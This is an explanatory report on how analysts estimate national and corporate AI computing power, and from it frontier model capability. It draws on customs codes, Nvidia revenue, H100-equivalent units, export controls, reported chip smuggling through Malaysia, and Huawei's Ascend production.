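# What flows of AI chips and cloud computing can show about frontier AI capability

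## The question, the units and the steps from a chip to a model

Companies train and run modern AI models on specialized processors, mostly Nvidia's, which they buy for their own data centers or rent from cloud companies. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, cross borders and draw a great deal of power, so they leave traces in customs files and company accounts. Analysts use these traces to judge how capable a country's or a company's best AI systems are, or soon will be. They are mainly interested in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. They count chips mainly because outsiders can rarely test such a model before its release, whereas the hardware for it has to arrive months earlier. The inference from chips to capability is indirect, however, and the first difficulty is deciding whose chips they are.

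### Location, ownership and use

A Singapore company might buy an Nvidia server assembled in Taiwan, install it in a data center in Malaysia and rent it to an AI developer in China. An analyst would assign the server to Malaysia when counting chips by location, to Singapore when counting by ownership and to China when counting by use. Customs files would list Taiwan as the exporter. Location determines which government can inspect the server, and ownership determines who can rent it to someone else next year. Use matters most for judging capability, but it is also the hardest to observe from outside.

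Real deals come close to this. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance would use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, which Aolani Cloud would own and operate. Reuters said in The Straits Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* that it could not immediately verify the report. Aolani's nationality is also open to argument, since Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity in Malaysia* (2026) describes it as Singapore-founded, while The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* mentions a holding company in the Cayman Islands.

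Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles much of the public data on AI hardware, counts chips by location, owner and user. It estimates location mainly from customs data, in a database introduced in *Geopolitics of AI*, and ownership from vendors' disclosures and analysts' estimates. For use, it models five leading developers individually in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). These counts can give very different results. OpenAI owns almost none of the hardware it runs on, so in a count by owner its computing power appears under Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies. In a count by use, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

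### From a shipment to a capable model

To get from a customs entry to a claim about a model, an analyst has to establish seven things in order: the shipment, the installation, the owner, the user, the share of computing used for training, the size of the training run, and the capability of the resulting model.

Shipment records can disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Company accounts may not show where chips are used. Singapore supplied about 18% of Nvidia's revenue in its fiscal year 2025, but Nvidia assigns revenue to the place where it bills the customer, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'* explains.

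Chips go into service some time after Nvidia sells them. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers the chips to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. Epoch AI allows between one and a half and six months from then until the chips are running. Some wait longer. In a letter, Senator Cotton's office cited a report that US officials had found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center.

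Several parties often have a claim on the same data center. A technology company may share one with outside investors through a joint venture, or pledge it as collateral for a loan. A more complicated case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the US Commerce Department put on its trade blacklist in November 2026. According to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba paid Megaspeed and other companies around $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia. In return, the subsidiary took a pledge over some of their assets, and Megaspeed's Malaysian unit reportedly pledged its entire business as collateral. Alibaba says that the subsidiary never diverted restricted chips. A customer with a legal claim on its supplier's assets has more rights than a tenant but isn't the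 owner, and a database with a single "owner" column can't record that claim.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* reports where the large machines are, but notes that their location does not necessarily determine who uses them, because many are available through the cloud. An estimate can also exclude rented chips by design. Epoch AI's smuggling figures cover only hardware physically moved into China, not computing that Chinese customers rent abroad. An analyst who wants to count all the computing that Chinese developers can use has to find a figure for the rented part and add it.

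Identifying who uses the chips still leaves open what they use them for. Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its other products and outside cloud customers. Meta runs much of its advertising on large recommendation models. Epoch AI cannot say which of these broad uses takes the most computing power at the biggest cloud companies. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI's share of the world's working AI computing power was 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, which covers research and answering users as well as training. A country's total AI computing power is therefore a poor measure of the resources behind its best model.

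The size of a training run depends on how many chips it used, how long they ran, and how close they came to their rated speed. Failed runs and slow connections reduce it. Two developers can use the same computing power and get models of unequal capability because one has better data or better training methods. Analysts use the term "algorithmic progress" for improvements in methods that let developers reach the same capability with less computing power.

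A count of chips inside China understates what Chinese developers can use if it omits smuggled and rented hardware, but treating the whole count as training capacity overstates that capacity. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

### Why analysts chose computing power

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the standard case for watching chips. They compared computing power with the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which people can easily copy. They argued that computing power is detectable, because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in buildings that need conspicuous amounts of power and cooling. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. It is quantifiable, because chips can be counted and have published specifications. And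 very few firms control the supply: Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines that TSMC needs.

They were writing about governance and wanted to show where governments could intervene. Measuring capability requires only the part of their argument about detecting and quantifying. Excludability still helps indirectly, because export licences and blacklists produce records analysts can read. But the argument fits chips better than hours of chip time, because a seller can withhold a chip at the border, while withholding an hour of computing in a Malaysian data center requires finding out who the data center's customers are and who owns them.

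### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, has a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At that peak, it would perform about 1.7 × 10^20 operations in a day. A thousand H100s averaging 40% of peak would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 30 days.

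Training compute is the total number of operations that a developer spends on training a model. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside a model) for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text, and inference takes two operations per parameter per token. Training a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^24 operations (FLOP), and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14. About 30 billion such answers use as much computing as the training run, so a popular product can easily need more chips than the training of the model behind it.

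To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. A chip's value in H100e is its peak 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the H100's rate, so Epoch AI counts some 700,000 of them at a campus in Indiana as 470,000 H100e.

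US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. For the H100, that gives 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale, so a chip gets the same score for 8-bit operations as for half as many 16-bit operations. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, set a threshold of 12 million TPP for remote access to chips, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That is about 758 H100s.

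Capability can be measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks) into a single score. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark at the same time as the ability of each model, so it can compare models that have few tests in common. The index can also be used to measure capability lag, the number of months by which one country's or company's best model trails the first model elsewhere to reach the same score. If an American model first scores 150 in January and a Chinese model first does so in August, the lag is seven months. In June, before the Chinese model reaches 150, an analyst can say only that the lag is at least five months.

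The ByteDance cluster shows how the units fit together. Epoch AI rates each Blackwell chip in this kind of server at 2.53 H100e, so 36,000 of them come to about 91,000 H100e, or 1.4 billion TPP. If ByteDance gave 30% of the cluster to one training run for 100 days, and the chips averaged 35% of their 8-bit peak, the run would use about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Using 60% of the cluster would double that, and switching to 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at roughly half the speed, would return it to about 1.6 × 10^26. These percentages are invented, and even a perfect record of the shipment would not show which were right.

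### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

H100e measures a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic speed. A chip also has to fetch data from memory, and this often limits how fast a model can generate text. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 and therefore counts as exactly one H100e, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory rather than 80 and reads it at 4.8 terabytes per second rather than 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The investment firm Wing, in *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, puts the resulting output at up to 1.9 times the H100's on one widely used model. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as only about 0.15 H100e, yet its memory is larger and faster than the H100's.

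Links between chips matter most in training, where thousands of processors must keep exchanging intermediate results. Nvidia's H800, an earlier chip for China, had the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but slower links, a difference that H100e does not reflect. H100e also omits software. Two chips with the same rating can do different amounts of useful work if one has poorly tuned programs, and a developer who changes supplier may spend months getting its code to run well.

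The difference can be large in aggregate. In a November 2026 analysis listed in *AI chips*, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models through long series of actions) grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. H100e is still a reasonable unit for estimating how much training a stock of chips could support, but it is a much weaker guide to how many users or agents those chips can serve.

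### The export rules behind the flows

Some of these chips exist only because of US export rules, which have also determined where the others go. Five decisions did most of the work:

- October 2022: BIS restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture its own.
- October 2023: BIS extended the limits to less powerful chips and replaced its test of link speed with one of performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains, which caught the H800.
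- April 2025: the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.
- December 2025: President Trump said that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government.
- November 2026: BIS extended its licence requirements to chips for data centers abroad that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power over a network.

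As the limits on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they appeared able to rent them in these nearby countries.

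## Reading customs records

A company that ships a server across a border files a customs declaration with the server's value, origin, destination and product code. Governments publish monthly totals from these declarations for each product code and trading partner. The totals don't show which chips were shipped or who bought them. An analyst who wants to know how many AI chips reached Malaysia therefore has to start from a dollar figure for "computers" and estimate how much of it was AI hardware, whether the hardware stayed in Malaysia, and how much computing power the money bought.

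### The product codes

Almost every country classifies goods with the Harmonized System (HS), whose six-digit codes have the same meaning everywhere. Four of these codes cover most AI hardware.

| HS code | What it covers | AI hardware under the code | Other goods under the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 854231 | Processors and controllers, as loose chips | An AI chip before a factory mounts it on a board | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |
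| 847150 | Processing units of computers | Complete AI servers | Office servers, desktop computers without a screen |
| 847180 | Other units of computers | Boards and cards carrying AI chips | Ordinary graphics and sound cards |
| 847330 | Parts and accessories of computers | Boards carrying AI chips, server trays | Memory modules, cases, fans |

None of these codes isolates AI chips, because the Harmonized System sorts goods by type, regardless of speed. An H100 and the controller in a washing machine both fall under code 854231. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data site OEC, uses that code as a stand-in for AI chips and puts world imports at $304 billion in 2023, a total that includes processors for phones and cars. World Trade Atlas, a smaller site that combines similar codes, warns that "AI-related" is an editorial label and that the codes cover all processors,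 memory and computer assemblies.

The US government ran into the same problem when it wanted to tax AI chips. According to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, shared by the electronics trade association ECIA, the government imposed a 25% tariff in January 2026 on certain advanced semiconductors. It applies to goods under customs codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 that also meet set performance parameters. Without the parameters, the tariff would also have applied to office servers and laptop parts. Importers now have to establish which of their goods meet the parameters, so US customs should hold a much more precise record of AI hardware than the codes provide, but outside analysts will benefit only if the government publishes it.

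Countries can add their own digits to the six-digit international code. The United States uses ten digits in its import statistics, and the European Union uses eight. US codes under 8473.30 separate circuit boards from other parts, so an analyst can leave out cases and fans. National codes usually describe a product's form in more detail but still don't give its speed.

Customs records help most when a country publishes the number of items as well as their value, because value divided by number gives an average price. If a line in the records contains 1,000 servers worth $250 million, they average $250,000 each, which is plausible for a server with eight leading AI chips and far too much for an office server. Mixed shipments weaken this test. If the same line also contained 50,000 office servers at $2,500 each, the average would fall to about $7,400 and look unremarkable, although AI servers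 would still make up two-thirds of the value.

### The Federal Reserve's figures

The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) adds up three of the four codes (8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30), leaving out loose processors. Its world figures come mainly from the United Nations' trade database and Chinese customs, and its figures for trade between Taiwan and the United States come from the two governments' statistics. The note acknowledges that the three codes include goods unrelated to AI and miss AI goods under other codes.

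The published data tables give no unit, but the numbers only make sense as billions of dollars. On that reading, world imports of these goods were about $278 billion in 2022, $249 billion in 2023 and $393 billion in 2024. They were $322 billion in the first seven months of 2025, 58% more than in the same months of 2024. The United States accounted for most of the growth. It imported $5.8 billion of these goods in January 2022 and $24.3 billion in July 2025, when it took almost half of the world total.

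Imports under the three codes fell by a tenth in 2023, even though demand for the H100 took off that year. AI servers were still a small part of the total, so weak demand for ordinary computers and parts could easily outweigh their growth. By 2025 AI hardware had become large enough to drive the total. The basket is therefore a better guide to AI in recent years than in early ones, and its growth rate since 2022 mixes two quite different markets.

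Import totals depend as much on the choice of codes as on the period. OEC uses 847180 alone to measure servers and finds $35 billion of world imports in 2023, about a seventh of the Federal Reserve's three-code total for that year. Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion* describes a much broader study, which also counts electrical equipment, networking gear, cooling systems and specialty materials, and puts AI-related goods at 23% of all US imports in 2025. That basket suits a study of how the AI boom affects the trade deficit, but it is nearly useless for counting chips because almost half of it consists of goods that don't compute anything.

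Even two governments recording the same trade can disagree about the codes. Analysts call the comparison of one country's exports with its partner's imports "mirror statistics". The Federal Reserve's monthly figures for trade from Taiwan to the United States add up as follows for 2024, in billions of dollars:

| HS code | US record of imports from Taiwan | Taiwan's record of exports to the US |
|---|---|---|
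| 847150 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 847180 | 6.7 | 31.8 |
| 847330 | 25.0 | 6.8 |
| Total | 47.6 | 54.5 |

The two governments' figures match closely for complete processing units but differ by a factor of nearly five for "other units". The most likely reason is that Taiwanese exporters declare boards carrying chips as units of a computer, while American importers declare many of the same boards as parts, and both descriptions are defensible. An analyst who used only code 847180 would find a huge trade in one government's data and a modest one in the other's. Adding the three codes together reduces the gap to 13%.

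The two countries' figures for 847150 also stopped matching. From May to July 2025, the United States recorded $21.6 billion of imports from Taiwan under that code, while Taiwan recorded only about $13.5 billion of exports. Taiwan's exports under 847330 jumped from $1.0 billion in June to $4.8 billion in July. Exporters may simply have started using a different code, which someone who saw only the 847330 figures could mistake for a sudden boom in server parts.

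### How goods get lost or counted twice

Most AI chips reach their users inside other products. If a factory in Taiwan builds eight chips into a server and ships it to Texas, customs records list the server as a computer, and the chips don't count toward US semiconductor imports. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) notes that the United States has roughly balanced chip trade with Taiwan, even though many American companies depend on Taiwanese factories. This is partly because semiconductor codes leave out chips that arrive inside finished machines.

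Mexico causes the opposite error. Companies send boards and components there for assembly and then truck the finished servers north. Suppose Taiwan ships $100 million of boards to Mexico, and Mexican plants turn them into servers worth $130 million for American buyers. World imports rise by $230 million because the same chips are counted twice. A count by location has to subtract what Mexico sends on, or it will overstate Mexico's data center capacity. The study that Business Today describes found that Mexico supplied about a quarter of US imports of AI-related goods. In the Federal Reserve's figures, Mexico's own imports under the three codes rose from $1.4 billion in May 2024 to $4.4 billion in May 2025.

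Hong Kong traders re-export many of the goods they import without changing them. If a shipment goes from Taiwan to Hong Kong and then to Shenzhen, adding the imports of Hong Kong and mainland China counts it twice. The Federal Reserve reports the two as one group, which suits a study of Chinese access to chips if trade between them is excluded. But this grouping also assigns to China any goods that Hong Kong traders later sell to Vietnam or India.

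Singapore is less of a problem in customs data than in Nvidia's accounts, which record sales by billing address. If a Singapore company buys a server that ships directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, Taiwanese and Malaysian customs records both show that route. But the invoice can still affect the declared value, so if a reseller in Singapore adds a margin, the Malaysian records may show a higher value for the same chips.

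Taiwan, the world's main source of AI servers, is hard to find in international trade databases. The United Nations doesn't publish data for it as a separate country, and the trade data that World Trade Atlas and OEC use list it as "Other Asia, nes", short for "not elsewhere specified". An analyst who searches those data for "Taiwan" gets no results and may wrongly conclude that it exports no AI servers. Taiwan's own statistics avoid this problem and come out sooner.

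Timing adds a smaller error, because imported chips don't go into use immediately. Chips imported in March might start running in May or in September, depending on when the building and its power supply are ready. When imports are growing quickly, total imports to date will overstate how many chips are running.

### Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer

Epoch AI tried to correct for these problems in its AI Chip Imports explorer, an open database. Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced it in October 2026, and Epoch AI updated it in November. The explorer combines customs records from around the world with domestic production data to estimate each country's share of AI chips. Epoch AI concludes that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

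The method relies on nearly all advanced AI chips being packaged in Taiwan, as *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports. In packaging, a factory joins the processor to its memory and mounts both on a base. Almost every chip used abroad must therefore first be exported from Taiwan, so Taiwan's export records are a nearly complete list of first destinations. The flow is also large enough to stand out. *Is Taiwan’s AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) puts Taiwan's total exports for January to August 2026 at $574.3 billion and the share of data-processing machines at 33.5%, which comes to about $192 billion.

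Getting from Taiwanese exports to national shares of computing power takes several steps, whoever does it:

1. Sort the exports by code and destination, and separate AI hardware from ordinary computers, for instance by average price.
2. Follow hardware that stops in an assembly country to its next border. If Taiwan sent $6 billion of AI hardware to the United States, $3 billion to Mexico and $1 billion to Malaysia, the US share would be 60%. If Mexican plants forwarded nine-tenths of theirs to American buyers, it would be 87%.
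3. Convert the value into chips and the chips into computing power, allowing for the models each country can buy.
4. Add chips that never cross a border, above all those that Chinese companies make for the Chinese market.

Converting to computing power changes the result a great deal. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces the explorer's figures, gives China 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power, so the average chip that went to China was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes the gap to China's reliance on weaker chips and to export controls.

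The US share has also been rising. Banyan Hill puts it at 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The average over the whole period is 72%, so the first half of 2026 must account for more computing power than 2022, 2023 and 2024 combined. Rounding makes this comparison approximate, but most of the computing power in the explorer must be recent, so an error in the latest customs data would matter far more than an error in the early years.

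Between 2022 and 2024, the United States took 31% of world imports under the raw customs codes in the Federal Reserve's basket, and China and Hong Kong together took 24%. The explorer, which processes the customs data further, puts the American share about twice as high for the same years. Much of the difference comes from its corrections for ordinary computers and parts, servers assembled in Mexico, and the weaker chips that China could buy. These corrections are reasonable, but each rests on an estimate.

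Epoch AI's list of known AI supercomputers, which the Federal Reserve's note also uses, gives a similar figure for the United States. Epoch AI compiled the list from reports about individual machines, a different kind of evidence. In July 2025 the United States had 69% of the computing capacity on the list and China had 18%. The agreement on the United States is encouraging, but the list covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and the Federal Reserve treats the Chinese figure as a lower bound.

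The explorer counts chips by location, and smuggled ones are hard to place, because a customs record shows only the destination that somebody declared.

### From dollars to H100-equivalents

Taiwan recorded $1,873.89 million of computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $401.92 million in March 2024 and $3.4 million in March 2023. The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim noticed the figures in data from Taiwan's International Trade Administration, and Tom's Hardware reported them.

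Turning this into computing power requires two further numbers, the share of the trade that was AI servers and the price per H100e:

H100e = value of trade × AI share ÷ price per H100e

The price should include everything that arrives with the chip, such as memory, other processors and the server's casing, because the customs value includes them too. At $25,000 per H100e, a server with eight H100s costs $200,000. At $17,700 per H100e, a Blackwell chip, which counts as 2.53 H100e, costs about $44,800 with its share of the server. Both prices are assumptions, the first for an older generation of hardware and the second for a newer one. Newer chips usually cost more each but less per unit of computing power.

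| Share of trade that was AI servers | At $25,000 per H100e | At $17,700 per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75,000 | 106,000 |
| 75% | 56,000 | 79,000 |
| 50% | 37,000 | 53,000 |
| 25% | 19,000 | 26,000 |

The highest estimate is more than five times the lowest, mostly because the AI share is uncertain. Earlier months can help narrow the range. If Malaysia's ordinary computer trade with Taiwan had stayed at its March 2023 level of $3.4 million, almost all of the $1.87 billion would be new AI hardware. Counting all of the March 2024 trade as ordinary is more cautious and leaves $1.47 billion, or about 59,000 H100e at the higher price and 83,000 at the lower. Office computers are unlikely to explain growth this fast, so the upper rows of the table are more likely than the lower ones. But the March 2023 figure is strangely small for trade between two electronics exporters, and it may reflect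 a quiet month or a difference in coding.

The 36,000 Blackwell chips that ByteDance reportedly arranged to use in Malaysia would cost about $1.6 billion at $17,700 per H100e. A single large customer could therefore account for most of the trade recorded in a month like March 2025, so multiplying that month by twelve is a poor way to estimate a year's trade. The result would be almost 900,000 H100e even at the higher price. Buyers also had a reason to hurry. Tom's Hardware connects the purchases with the approach of the AI Diffusion Rule, a US regulation that would have limited chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before it took effect.

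A second figure suggests that March was not an outlier. Fudzilla (2025), a technology news site, reported that Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of processors from Taiwan in two months of 2025, more than in the whole of 2024. At the two prices, that would be 136,000 to 192,000 H100e if all of it was AI hardware. But the report refers to "processors", while the Taiwanese figure refers to computers. Journalists may have been describing the same servers in different words, in which case adding the two totals would count them twice. If the figures instead came from different customs codes, using only one would miss part of the trade.

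The hardware may also have since left Malaysia. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that Malaysia's and China's records of their server trade don't match. An estimate of what arrived in Malaysia is therefore an upper limit on what remained there.

A price per H100e that works for Malaysia can be badly wrong for China. An H20 is equivalent to about 0.15 H100e, so if it sold for $12,000, the price per H100e would be $80,000. In the Federal Reserve's data, imports by China and Hong Kong under the three codes rose from $8.8 billion in February 2025 to $18.7 billion in March, the month before the licence requirement for the H20. Chinese companies may have been stocking up, but this can't be confirmed from the codes. If the whole increase was AI hardware, it would be about 400,000 H100e at $25,000 each, but only 124,000 if the hardware was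 H20s at $80,000 per H100e.

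## Counting chips from makers' sales and factory output

Nvidia rarely says how many AI chips it has sold, but it reports its revenue from them every quarter, and an analyst can divide that revenue by a typical price to estimate the number. Nvidia's accounts are a cleaner starting point than customs records because they separate AI hardware from office servers and phone processors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses this method for Nvidia and adapts it for makers that publish less. Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the computing power in Epoch AI's count, so an error in its figures affects the total more than a similar error in any other maker's.

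### From Nvidia's revenue to computing power

Nvidia splits its data center revenue into compute, which is mostly chips and servers, and networking, the equipment that connects them. Between February and October 2025, compute brought in $111.0 billion of the $131.4 billion total, or 84%. Compute also includes some software and cloud services, so Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of compute revenue comes from hardware.

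The next step is to split this revenue by chip model. Nvidia doesn't publish a regular breakdown, but its executives often describe the split when discussing results with investors. Prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia sells some chips alone and others inside complete servers. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro also build many servers themselves and keep the revenue from the other parts. Epoch AI therefore uses a price between that of a bare chip and a chip's share of a full server. For the GB200, the most common form of Nvidia's Blackwell chip in early 2025, it uses $33,000 to $42,000, although a full rack costs up to $49,000 per chip.

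Nvidia gave unusually clear figures for February to April 2025, so that quarter makes a good worked example. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports compute revenue of $33.8 billion for the following quarter, down 1%, which puts February to April at about $34.1 billion. Subtracting 3% for software and cloud services leaves $33.1 billion. Nvidia said that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue and that sales of the H20, the weaker chip for China, were $4.6 billion. The remaining $5.3 billion would be H100s and H200s. The prices below are the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges.

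| Chip | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | $23.2 billion | $37,200 | 620,000 | 2.53 | 1.57 million |
| H100 and H200 | $5.3 billion | $25,600 | 210,000 | 1 | 0.21 million |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 400,000 | 0.15 | 0.06 million |
| Total | $33.1 billion | | 1.23 million | | 1.84 million |

The total would be between 1.6 million H100e, if every price were at the top of its range, and 2.1 million, if every price were at the bottom. Errors in the split between models would widen this gap further. In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals, the top is about twice the bottom. The table also shows that a count of chips can mislead, because the H20 made up a third of the chips Nvidia sold that quarter but only 3% of the computing power.

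Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave shipment figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's model. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and six million Blackwells, excluding sales to China. He was counting Blackwell dies, the pieces of silicon inside each chip. Each Blackwell has two, so he was describing three million chips. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. At 2.53 H100e per Blackwell, Huang's figures come to 11.6 million H100e and Epoch AI's to 10.7 million, a difference of about 7%. That is a good result for a method based on press reports of prices, though it is partly luck, because the model's overestimate of Hoppers offset some of its underestimate of Blackwells.

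Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. This has a limited effect on its totals because most of the stock is new. Most of it is new because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

### Makers that publish less

Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, roughly 65% of it from custom processors. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid about $12 billion of that. Epoch estimates the price of each chip by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the manufacturing cost. A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make, and a margin of around 60% brings the price to about $12,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

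Indirect estimates can be far off, as one for Amazon's Trainium2 chip was. Epoch AI used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two campuses built for the AI developer Anthropic held about a million of these chips. It then had to guess what share of all Trainium2 chips that was, and in January 2026 it published a total of 2.5 million. A month later Amazon said it had 1.4 million. The estimate for the two campuses may well have been right, in which case they held about 70% of the chips rather than the 40% implied by Epoch AI's total.

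Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, has sales that are easier to count because its annual report gives the number of units sold. After excluding small chips for other devices, Epoch AI estimates that it sold about 110,000 AI chips in 2025, or 29,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

Analysts can also check sales estimates against the supply of parts. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how Epoch uses chip sales to estimate the silicon wafers, packaging capacity and memory needed to make the chips, then compares these with estimates of factory output. If the chips would have needed more memory than the world made, either the sales estimate must be too high or the supply estimate too low.

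### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides the sales among buyers. This is simple for TPUs, because Google was their only direct buyer until 2026. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates, companies' accounts and capital spending, and its own research on large data centers.

By this count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the tracked computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, about five million H100e, or a quarter of the roughly 20 million that makers had sold. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, or roughly one million H100e, and their share had been falling.

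That million leaves out smuggled chips. It also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks only ownership. ByteDance's reported cluster in Malaysia, at about 91,000 H100e, would alone add 9% to the computing power available to Chinese companies. The customs-based estimate of China's share is higher, at about 10%. The ownership data also leaves out Cambricon, but its chips add so little computing power that this explains very little of the difference.

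### Estimating Huawei's output

Analysts get much less information from company accounts about Huawei, whose Ascend chips are China's leading alternative to Nvidia's. They instead estimate how many chips its suppliers' factories could support. Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, needs two processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the dies. Whichever part runs out first limits production.

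Many of the dies came from TSMC in Taiwan. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of them in violation of export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought the wafers through a proxy company, Sophgo. Those dies could make at most 1.45 million 910Cs, and fewer in practice because some went into an older chip.

Huawei now depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, where yield, the share of dies that work, is a serious problem. Defects fall at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one:

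yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield. With the same density of defects, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. By the same formula, about 18% of the 910C's roughly 665 mm² dies would work, compared with 35% of the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Huawei probably chose smaller dies for this reason, even though they made the new chip slower on paper than the 910C.

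Memory is the tighter limit. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung shipped seven million of them in the single month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. Epoch AI estimates how many were left for 2026 as follows:

1. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
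2. Huawei had already made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. Packaging ruins a fifth of the chips, so these used 7.6 million stacks.
3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would survive packaging.

Smuggled memory raises this to 430,000, by Epoch AI's admittedly speculative estimate. Huawei also makes the Ascend 950 in two versions, the 950DT with HBM and the 950PR with slower memory that is easier to get in China. Together, these sources give Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate for the year:

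| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 0.80 | 344,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | | about 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges.

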